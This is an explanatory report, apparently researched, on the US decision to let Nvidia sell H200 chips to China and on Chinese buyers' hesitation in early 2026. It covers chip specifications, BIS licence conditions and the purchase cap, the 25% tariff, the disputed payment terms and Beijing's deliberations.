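# Why Chinese buyers held back Nvidia H200 orders in early 2026, and what followed

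## The H200 chip, US export licences and Nvidia's position in China before December 2025

The H200 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence made by the US company Nvidia. On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, which US export rules had until then prevented. In February 2026 Chinese companies reportedly stopped placing orders until they knew whether the US government would grant the export licences and on what terms, and few chips reached them for the rest of the year. In 2025 these buyers had already seen a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, both permitted and refused, with the US and Chinese governments each refusing it at different times.

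### What the H200 does

AI developers use chips like the H200 for training and inference. Training creates a model, with thousands of chips working together on one calculation, often for weeks. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody sends it a question. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire identifies two chip properties that matter for both: processing performance, the number of calculations a chip completes per second, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data that moves on and off the chip per second. Training needs plenty of each. Inference often depends more on bandwidth, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's stored numbers and comparatively little multiplying them.

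Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024 as the top chip in its Hopper generation. It has the same processor as the older H100, but Nvidia added a sixth stack of memory and switched to a faster type. In its datasheet, Nvidia (2024) lists 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times the H100's.

By late 2025 Nvidia's best chips were from its Blackwell generation, but the previous generation, Hopper, was not obsolete. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in the week of Trump's announcement, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, including the top seven, ran mainly on Hopper chips.

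Estimates of how far the H200 trails Blackwell vary widely. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell in inference, but the Institute for Progress found that three choices inflated this figure. Nvidia ran Blackwell with 4-bit numbers and the H200 with 8-bit numbers, which alone roughly doubles the gap. It chose a workload that benefits from Blackwell's ability to link 72 chips tightly, compared with eight for the H200. It also compared performance per chip, although an H200 costs much less. The Institute estimated that, per dollar, the two perform about equally on many inference jobs, while Blackwell is up to five times better on the work that suits it best and about 1.5 times better in training. By that estimate, a Chinese lab could build an H200 training cluster as powerful as an American lab's Blackwell cluster for roughly 50% more money.

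The Institute was warning against large exports, so a finding that the H200 was powerful helped its case, but it published its calculations and the corrections look reasonable. Its analysis is weakest on 4-bit arithmetic. The Institute's sources said in 2025 that nobody was yet making full use of it in training, but if American labs learned to do so at scale, an H200 cluster would deliver only about a fifth of a Blackwell cluster's training performance per dollar.

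### Six times the H20, or thirteen?

The H20 is also a Hopper chip. Nvidia cut down its processing performance to fit under the US export thresholds and sold it in China. Sources agree that the H200 is much faster and disagree by a factor of two on how much. A Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) put it at roughly six times the H20's performance. The figure in TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) is 13 times, from 3,958 teraflops against 296. (A teraflop here is a trillion calculations per second, on 8-bit numbers.)

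The larger ratio comes from a mismatch. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet marks the 3,958 as "With sparsity". Sparsity means setting half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip those multiplications and doubles its theoretical speed. Models that haven't been modified this way don't run any faster. Without sparsity, the H200's speed is 1,979 teraflops, the "dense" figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

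The H20's 296, however, is already a dense figure, so TechInsights divided a sparse figure by a dense one. One can check this against the US government's measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A Reuters explainer, NDTV's *Trump Okays Nvidia H200 Sales To China*, gives scores of 15,840 for the H200 and 2,368 for the H20. Dividing both by eight gives 1,980 and 296, so the measure uses half of TechInsights' number for the H200 and all of its number for the H20.

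The like-for-like performance ratio is 6.7, so "about six" is slightly low and McGuire's "over six times" is about right. The Reuters explainer attributes "almost six" to the Institute for Progress, but the institute's teraflop figures also give 6.7. The lower figure may come from restating "6.7 times as powerful" as "5.7 times more powerful", which means the same thing.

The gap between the H20 and the H200 is far smaller in memory. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so the H200 has only 20% more bandwidth. The H20 was a respectable chip for serving existing models to customers, but the H200 was far better for training new ones.

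| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position in China, start of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Hopper, cut down for China) | 296 | 4.0 | US licences available, Beijing against purchases |
| H200 (Hopper) | 1,979 | 4.8 | US presumption of denial |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8.0 | US presumption of denial |

### How a US export licence works

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues it. *Part 750* of BIS's regulations sets out the procedure. The exporter applies for the licence and holds it, so Nvidia applies to export H200s and names the Chinese buyer as the recipient.

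BIS has nine days after registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, ask for more information or send the file to other departments, which for sensitive products are State, Defense and Energy. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to an advisory committee that decides by majority vote, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President.

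A licence application must be resolved or referred to the President within 90 days. Sellers cannot rely on that limit when planning, because the count pauses while BIS waits for answers from the applicant, negotiates conditions, checks the recipient through government channels or seeks assurances from a foreign government.

An export licence covers a stated product, use and set of parties, up to a fixed quantity and dollar value, usually for four years. Nvidia must pass on the conditions in writing to the parties they bind. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and it can order a carrier to turn back or unload goods already in transit. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) saw these powers as some reason for Washington's China hawks to relax, since the administration could release chips in small batches and withhold each approval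 until Beijing gave something in return. A Chinese company deciding whether to commit money would see the same powers as a risk to its delivery.

An application's chances also depend on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its own facts against stated conditions. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, so sellers have little reason to apply and can hardly promise a delivery date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, estimated that there would be 100 more applications a year because companies are likelier to apply when refusal is not the default. Before the change, the H200's processing performance was nine or ten times what the export thresholds allowed.

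### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had been designing around those thresholds for three years. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Until then, China had brought in 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, by McGuire's figures, so the company had a strong incentive to make slower versions that complied. A tighter rule in October 2023 covered those versions too, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

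In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia stopped shipping the chip, so the requirement was in effect a ban, and press accounts have since called it one.

The reversal came in July. David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, defended it by calling the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip". Former officials disagreed in a public letter, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025), that called the H20 a "potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and pointed to its strength in inference. Both descriptions fit the specifications above, Sacks's for the processor and the former officials' for the memory.

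Even then the licence requirement stayed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Nvidia still had to apply and that BIS would weigh the costs and benefits of each application, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China Highest-End Chip Tech* (2025). In August, some weeks after announcing that it would permit the sales, the administration let them go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue.

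Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says the government barred Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products in September. The Institute for Progress describes a narrower ban, on importing the H20 and another cut-down model, the RTX 6000D. On its reading, Beijing had still not restricted the H200 by December.

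Observers also disagreed about China's motive for the refusal. ITIF thought the refusal was sincere and that China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, even where these lagged, because it cared most about its own chipmakers. McGuire thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips out of Washington, since Chinese factories could not come close to meeting demand and any American chip would have helped.

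The state of domestic competition gives some support to both McGuire and ITIF. Huawei's 910B, at 5,120 on the US measure of chip performance, had already passed the H20's 2,368, so Beijing could reject the H20 without giving up the fastest chip in the country. NDTV notes that Chinese internet companies still preferred the H20 because developers write their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rewrite code to switch. But no Chinese chip matched the H200. Huawei's best, the 910C, scored 12,032 against the H200's 15,840 and had two-thirds of its bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to have an equal chip until the end of 2027. McGuire's view therefore implies that Beijing should have welcomed the H200 when Trump offered it, while ITIF's implies that Beijing had more reason to keep it out, because a better American chip was a bigger threat to Huawei's sales. The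 H20 episode cannot settle this, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 in 2026 is a better test.

### Two permissions

Every H200 sale to a Chinese company needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments. Nvidia must get a US export licence from BIS, and the buyer must get Chinese import approval, which is Beijing's permission to buy the chips and bring them through customs. Neither government is bound by the other's decision, and when Trump made his announcement in December 2025, it was unclear whether Beijing would let anyone buy.

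China's approval process is much harder to describe than the American one. BIS follows published rules that set deadlines and require written reasons for a refusal. Chinese regulators gave their instructions on Nvidia chips to the companies concerned, and outsiders mostly learned of them from press reports citing unnamed sources. A buyer in Beijing probably knew more than outsiders about what its government wanted, but less about the progress of Nvidia's paperwork in Washington.

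Nvidia's experience with the H20 had already shown that its sales in China depended on both US export licences and Chinese permission to buy. From April to July 2025, Nvidia could not ship the H20 to China, although Chinese companies were free to buy it. By late September, Nvidia could get licences, but its Chinese customers had been told not to buy the chip.

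## The US permission and its conditions, December 2025 to January 2026

Trump (2025), in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, wrote that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security, and that "$25%" would go to the United States. A White House official confirmed that he meant 25%, up from 15% in the August deal on the H20, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could ship or list the conditions, which the Commerce Department was still working out. For the next five weeks, Chinese companies knew little more than which chip they might buy and what share Washington wanted.

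### Why the White House offered the H200

In the post, Trump cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. Officials gave reporters a more strategic account. In *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that some in the White House saw the H20's failure as a win for Huawei, which no longer had to compete with it once Beijing told companies to stop buying the chip. They hoped that the H200, whose power alarmed critics, was powerful enough for Beijing to let it in.

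According to a person familiar with the deliberations, cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), officials considered everything from allowing no AI chip sales to China to allowing all of them in order to overwhelm Huawei. They decided to allow the H200 and keep Blackwell for other customers, mainly American ones, which they estimated would leave US buyers 18 months ahead. They also thought the security risk was fairly low, because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. They judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips.

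That comparison works only for whole systems. CloudMatrix needs 384 of Huawei's 910C chips to match Nvidia, more than five times as many as Nvidia uses, and is somewhat less efficient, as Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* pointed out. Huawei is a serious rival at the system level only if it can make chips in very large numbers.

US officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, Bloomberg reported, although a US estimate in June had put its 2025 output at just 200,000. Outside estimates were far lower. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, averaged two forecasts for the year. One was 300,000 910Cs, limited by the supply of memory, and the other was 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model. The average was equivalent to 390,000 H200s. CNAS warned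 that output could be much higher if China solved its memory shortage, but unless it does, the White House figure looks several times too high. McGuire also objected in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that, by Huawei's own published plans, its 2026 chips would perform worse than its best existing ones.

In the same collection Michael Horowitz, a technology and defence scholar, noted that a later shift in US policy towards China could bring the controls back. Some members of Congress already opposed the decision. Several Democratic senators called it a "colossal economic and national security failure", and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, told Reuters that China would use the chips to strengthen its military and surveillance.

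### What Nvidia had to prove

BIS released the licensing rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The switch to case-by-case review covered only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applied to chips shipped to China from any other country and to chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Alibaba, for example, could not use the new route to equip a data centre in Singapore.

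To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify a list of facts about the chip, the market and the buyer, or commit to certifying them before shipping the chips. An application with neither is subject to the presumption of denial. BIS and the other departments can still refuse an application even if the certifications are complete.

The performance thresholds were the easiest condition to meet. A chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,840 and 4,800. This was the only condition a buyer could check for itself from a datasheet. Nvidia must also report these figures, along with the chip's memory capacity, power consumption and the speed of its connections to other chips, and explain any change to the specifications since launch.

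An independent laboratory then has to confirm the specifications. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. It may test a sample it picks from each batch, but every shipment needs a certificate before it can leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which stops case-by-case review for each exporter using it until that exporter finds another. Chinese buyers had no part in choosing the laboratory and could not estimate how long the queue would be, and a licence would not have protected them from a delay at this stage.

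The requirement on American supply is much harder to meet. Nvidia must show that there are enough H200s in the United States and that exports to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, including Blackwell. Nvidia must also certify that production for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

CNAS doubted that anyone could honestly certify this. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, uses the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging for the H200 as for Blackwell, and its chief executive had said that capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, with roughly 60% of the market for the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, had sold out through 2026. Nvidia could presumably make a decent case for chips it had already built, but new production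 for China would compete with Blackwell for almost all the same inputs.

The wording also gives American customers priority over Chinese buyers, even after a licence is granted. Exports must not delay "any existing or new orders" from American customers, allowing for normal lead times. A Chinese company could sign a contract in January, Nvidia could get the licence in March, and the order could still be delayed by an American company that ordered in April. The Chinese company could not see Nvidia's order book, and even Nvidia could not know what orders would arrive later.

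### The cap on Chinese purchases

The rule also limits total sales to China. For each model of chip, the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of that shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application. All H200s have the same performance, so the limit for this chip is one H200 for China for every two sold in America. Nvidia has to give BIS the American sales figures.

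McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. The limit for all Chinese buyers together was half that number, or 1 million. If the first few licences covered 600,000 chips, the remaining buyers would have to compete for 400,000, regardless of how many they wanted or Nvidia had promised them. McGuire writes that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered twice the limit, so cutting every order by the same proportion would have left each company with half its order.

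The CNAS estimate starts from a similar number but arrives at a lower limit, because its 2 million is Nvidia's total sales of the H200 worldwide. CNAS assumed that 85% went to American customers, a share it worked out from data on where the world's AI supercomputers are:

- 2 million × 85% = 1.7 million H200s sold for use in the United States
- 1.7 million × 50% = 850,000 H200s for China

Including a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. With a limit of 850,000, the late buyers in the example above would have only 250,000 chips to share. CNAS's calculation is the more careful of the two, but it relies on a rough split of Nvidia's Hopper sales between the H100 and H200, and the location of supercomputers is an imperfect guide to who bought the chips.

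Either figure is large. CNAS estimated that 890,000 chips was about twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026, and McGuire thought a million would be enough to build the largest AI data centre in the world. Forecasts differed on how much the limit would grow. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expected it to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter as American companies bought more. It based that rate on an analysis of Nvidia's production in 2024, when Hopper chips were still the most sought after. CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved to newer chips in early 2025, and its forecast seems more likely.

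To estimate its share of the allowance, a Chinese company needed to know Nvidia's American sales, how many chips Nvidia's other Chinese customers would apply for, and how many BIS would approve. Nvidia had to report only the first of these to BIS. The rule does not say how to divide the allowance between buyers. This gave companies a reason to order early, but it also made an early order worth less, because an order reserved nothing under the cap until the chips were licensed and shipped.

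### What the buyer had to disclose

The remaining conditions concern the buyer. Nvidia still signs the application, but it depends on the Chinese company for most of the evidence.

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also confirm that no military user, and no company on certain US blacklists, is a party to the sale or will be able to use the chips remotely. A buyer cannot be sure how American officials will classify it. McGuire thought the most likely customers were Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, and argued that all three had documented ties to China's military or security services. Tencent was already on a US Defense Department list of "Chinese Military Companies". That list is not one of the tests in the BIS rule, but the Defense Department is among the agencies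 that review licence applications, and Tencent could not know how much weight its officials would give the listing.

For customer checks, the buyer must describe how it will screen its own users to keep these parties from getting access to the chips, and how the site is physically secured. BIS did not publish a standard for what counts as adequate. Nvidia was resisting the customer-check terms in February, according to a Reuters report cited in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026).

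The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is in one of them. Much of China's AI industry rents its computing power from cloud companies, so a control on the buyer alone would miss most of the people who use the chips. A Chinese cloud company could have to give the US government a large part of its customer list, and would have to name those customers before it had the chips to offer them.

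Cloud companies also may not give a prohibited party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Nor may they transfer a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to any user not disclosed in the licence if the model was trained on the chips, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this second limit would stop a company such as Alibaba from training a model on H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download, as it has often done with its models. BIS might not have meant that, but a buyer could hardly assume so before seeing a licence's conditions.

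The licence terms also conflicted with Chinese law, which CNAS noted requires companies to assist the military and the security services. A Chinese buyer would be promising Washington to refuse help that Beijing could order it to give. CNAS raised this to show that the promise was worthless to the United States, but it also meant that the buyer might have to break either the licence terms or Chinese law.

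### The 25% tariff

Trump signed the tariff order on 14 January, a day after BIS released its rule. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The department had reported in December that the United States fully manufactured only about 10% of the chips it needed.

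The order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), is much narrower than that finding. It applies to chips within two small ranges of performance and bandwidth. CNAS found only two chips within those ranges that also qualified under the BIS rule, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The order exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government. Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, said the duty applied to chips "transshipped through the United States to other foreign countries", according to TTNews' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*.

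Under the BIS rule, H200s bound for China must be tested in a laboratory in the United States, and only chips exported from there qualify for case-by-case review. The chips therefore cross the Pacific twice, although TSMC makes them in Taiwan, a short flight from China, and there is no commercial reason for the detour. The importer pays 25% of their value when they enter the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but Trump's order rules this out.

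The detour avoids a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, forbids fees "in connection with" a licence application. An import tariff is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) called the tariff a constitutional workaround. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) was more cautious but raised serious doubts about whether the tariff complies with Section 232, the 2018 Act and the Constitution. A tariff meant to collect money on exports may not "adjust" imports in the sense of Section 232. A court might also see it as a licence fee, or as a tax on goods already on their way out of the country.

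The defence is that the tariff could in principle apply to some chips that stay in America, while an H200 made in America and sold to China would not be subject to it. Scharf's description weakens the first point, and the second mattered little in practice while TSMC was making the chips in Taiwan.

A successful lawsuit would not necessarily have helped buyers. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, Nvidia had little interest in suing, because the government could refuse the licences if it lost the tariff. Two Nvidia shareholders did sue in Delaware in January, but they sought access to company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

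Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) explained that Nvidia pays the duty before it sells the chips in China. How much of that cost Chinese buyers bear depends on the price Nvidia charges them. TechInsights thought chips were so scarce that Nvidia might raise its prices enough to recover the whole 25%, or more.

The size of the increase depends on the value that US customs officials tax. IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion on 900,000 chips, which implies a value of $30,000 each. If customs taxes that value, the duty is $7,500 and Nvidia has to charge $37,500 to keep $30,000 after the duty. But Trump told reporters that the government would make "25% of the sale". If the duty is 25% of the final price, Nvidia has to charge $40,000 and pay $10,000 in duty to keep the same amount. A buyer bearing the full cost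 would pay 25% more in the first case and 33% more in the second, excluding the extra freight and testing.

The rate might not last. Trump's order told the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that the President could decide whether to change the tariff, and a buyer ordering in January might well take delivery after that. *Reason* magazine suggested that some H200s could avoid the tariff under a new trade deal that let Taiwanese companies building American factories import a quota of chips duty-free. Nvidia evidently did not expect this, since its annual report, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, told investors that any H200 it shipped under the licensing programme would incur the 25% tariff.

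### Could BIS enforce the rule?

McGuire called the policy "strategically incoherent", arguing that BIS had accepted that selling these chips to China was dangerous and then created a way to sell them. He thought the conditions would probably block most or all exports if officials applied them faithfully, since Nvidia could not credibly certify that production for China had no effect on American supply. If officials applied them loosely, the conditions would do nothing about the dangers that had led to export controls.

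BIS can check some of the safeguards while the chips are still in the United States, so CNAS went too far in calling them "almost entirely unenforceable". A laboratory can measure an H200's performance, and BIS can compare Nvidia's exports with its American sales and stop issuing licences at the cap. The effect on American supply is harder to check. IAPS noted that an American customer whose order was late might complain, but TSMC had no similar reason to report shifting capacity to chips for China.

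The critics' strongest objection concerns what happens after delivery. A company in China can move the chips to another site or rent them to an undisclosed customer, and BIS would struggle to find out. CNAS cited Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Huawei probably used as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. IAPS added that nobody can switch off an H200 remotely, and that a buyer with hundreds of thousands of them has little to fear from losing access to more.

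Licensing the chips in small batches, the option Phillips-Robins had raised, would give BIS some leverage over such a buyer, but only for violations that BIS detected.

One proposed remedy is software that reports where a chip is. CNAS was somewhat encouraged by Nvidia's work on this. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) found that Nvidia's software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which would leave out the H200. Early versions were also accurate only to within a few hundred miles. They might show that a chip had left China, but not that it had moved from a commercial data centre to a military one in the same city.

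Tang and Tran also thought that Washington had not decided whether the controls were meant to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth, or merely influence how it developed, and the H200 decision did not settle the question. The weak controls after delivery would nearly defeat the rule's purpose if that was to keep the chips away from China's military, but some leakage would be tolerable if the aim was to keep Chinese developers using American technology while American companies stayed a generation ahead.

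The administration defended the policy mostly in the second way. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's press release that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology", and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia told Axios that the critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". Neither statement addressed how BIS would check on chips inside China.

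CNAS described the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration could change at any time, including by approving sales above the cap. That discretion also let officials be stricter than the text required, and the State Department was soon pressing for tougher terms. When Trump signed the tariff order, Nvidia still needed a licence for its Chinese customers, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by TTNews, put the wait at "weeks or months".

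## Orders, payment terms and Beijing's changing instructions, December 2025 to January 2026

Chinese companies began asking for the H200 before Washington's conditions were known. By 10 December, two days after Trump's post, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had asked Nvidia about buying the chip and wanted to place large orders if Beijing let them, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light*. They were also worried about supply, because Nvidia was making very few H200s while it concentrated on Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

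### Two million chips

Three weeks later, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order as China demand* (2025). Each chip cost around $27,000, depending on the size of the order, so 2 million would cost about $54 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said the whole Chinese market for AI chips could generate $50 billion in the coming years.

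Nvidia planned to fill the first orders from stock. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported on 22 December that Nvidia had told customers to expect 5,000 to 10,000 modules of eight chips each, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips, before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February. Even 80,000 chips would have covered only 4% of the reported orders. To supply more, Nvidia had asked TSMC to start new production in the second quarter of 2026. When Nvidia gave customers the February date, it had no US licence for these sales, and Beijing had not decided whether to let the chips in.

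Buyers liked the price, mainly in comparison with the H20. An eight-chip H200 module would cost about 1.5 million yuan, while an H20 module had cost about 1.2 million. For 25% more, buyers would get 6.7 times the processing performance but only 20% more memory bandwidth. The H200 was therefore much better value than the H20 for training, but no better for inference jobs that depend on bandwidth.

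The H200 module was also about 15% cheaper from Nvidia than on the grey market, where unofficial sellers were asking more than 1.75 million yuan. However, Reuters did not report whether Nvidia's price included Washington's 25%. If Nvidia added it on top, a module would cost 1.875 million yuan, more than the grey-market price.

### Interest, orders and purchase orders

A purchase order is a buyer's binding commitment to buy a stated quantity. Much of what the press called "orders" in these weeks was probably less firm. According to Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*, Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they were interested in more than 200,000 H200s, which committed neither company to buying any. The 2 million figure is harder to classify because Reuters' sources described these as orders that companies had placed, but did not say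 whether the buyers could still back out. The Financial Times' sources later gave a lower number, saying that Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders from China, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026).

Buyers had good reasons to ask for more chips than they needed. Nvidia had enough in stock for only about a third of the requests, and a request cost nothing until it became binding. If Nvidia allocated chips in proportion to requests, a company that wanted 200,000 would get more of them by asking for 400,000. There is no direct evidence that Chinese companies inflated their requests, but buyers often do this in a shortage, so the $54 billion may overstate what they were ready to spend.

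At the CES trade show in Las Vegas on 6 January, Huang said he expected no announcement from Beijing and would treat purchase orders as the sign of its approval. "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders," he said, as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. He also called Chinese demand "very high" and said Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain", according to Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*.

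Huang said in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had not yet received any orders from Chinese customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). This contradicts the 2 million figure only if that figure counted purchase orders. By 17 March, he was telling reporters that Nvidia had "received purchase orders from many customers", according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He would have had no reason to present this as a change if the December orders had been binding. The 2 million chips were most likely requests, some of them serious, from companies that could still withdraw. Nvidia was expanding production based on those requests.

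### The payment terms

Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 for surplus stock and purchase commitments after the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip made for China. On 8 January 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that Nvidia was making Chinese customers pay for H200s in full when they ordered, with no right to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration afterwards. In special circumstances they could put up commercial insurance or assets as collateral instead of cash.

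Nvidia had also usually required Chinese customers to pay in advance, one source said, but had sometimes accepted a deposit instead. It was being stricter with the H200 because it was unclear whether Beijing would allow the imports.

Under these terms, a company ordering 200,000 chips would pay $5.4 billion before it knew whether it could import them into China. If Chinese customs blocked the chips, Nvidia would keep the money and the buyer would have nothing it could use in China. Reuters did not report what would happen if Washington refused the export licence, which would leave Nvidia unable to deliver.

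An Nvidia spokesperson denied the report, saying the company asked for no money in advance and would never charge customers for chips they had not received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients*. Lee and Mo (2026) reported the denial for Reuters on 13 January in *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* and repeated their source's account alongside it.

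Nvidia's denial covers payment but not cancellation, so a buyer might owe nothing until delivery and still be unable to drop or change the order. The same week, The Information, a technology news site, reported that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that Nvidia disputed this too, again saying that it takes no payment for undelivered orders.

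Nvidia may have softened its terms after the first report, or the strict terms may have applied only to some customers, such as server makers. Nvidia's statement is on the record and the opposing account is anonymous, but the company had an obvious reason to avoid appearing to charge Chinese customers for their own government's indecision. It would be surprising if Nvidia had let them cancel freely after the H20 loss, but full prepayment remains unproven.

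### Computing power now or a home chip industry

Beijing first asked companies how many H200s they needed. On 10 December the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, and the industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to get each company's forecast. The officials promised guidance later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases following export rule*. On 12 December David Sacks concluded from news reports that China had seen through the American strategy. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, in Bloomberg Law's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). His conclusion was premature, because officials were still collecting the forecasts.

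The argument for buying was that Chinese developers needed the chips for training. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters that training the leading Chinese models still depended on Nvidia. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, estimated in Reuters' *Nvidia May Boost H200 Production on Surging China Demand* (2025) that the H200 had two to three times the computing performance of the best Chinese chips. By the US government's measure, the H200 is only about a third faster than Huawei's 910C, so Chiou may have meant performance in practice. Chiou also said that Chinese demand for AI chips exceeded what local factories could produce, which mattered more for Beijing's decision.

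Even in the domestic chip industry, not everyone objected to imports. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

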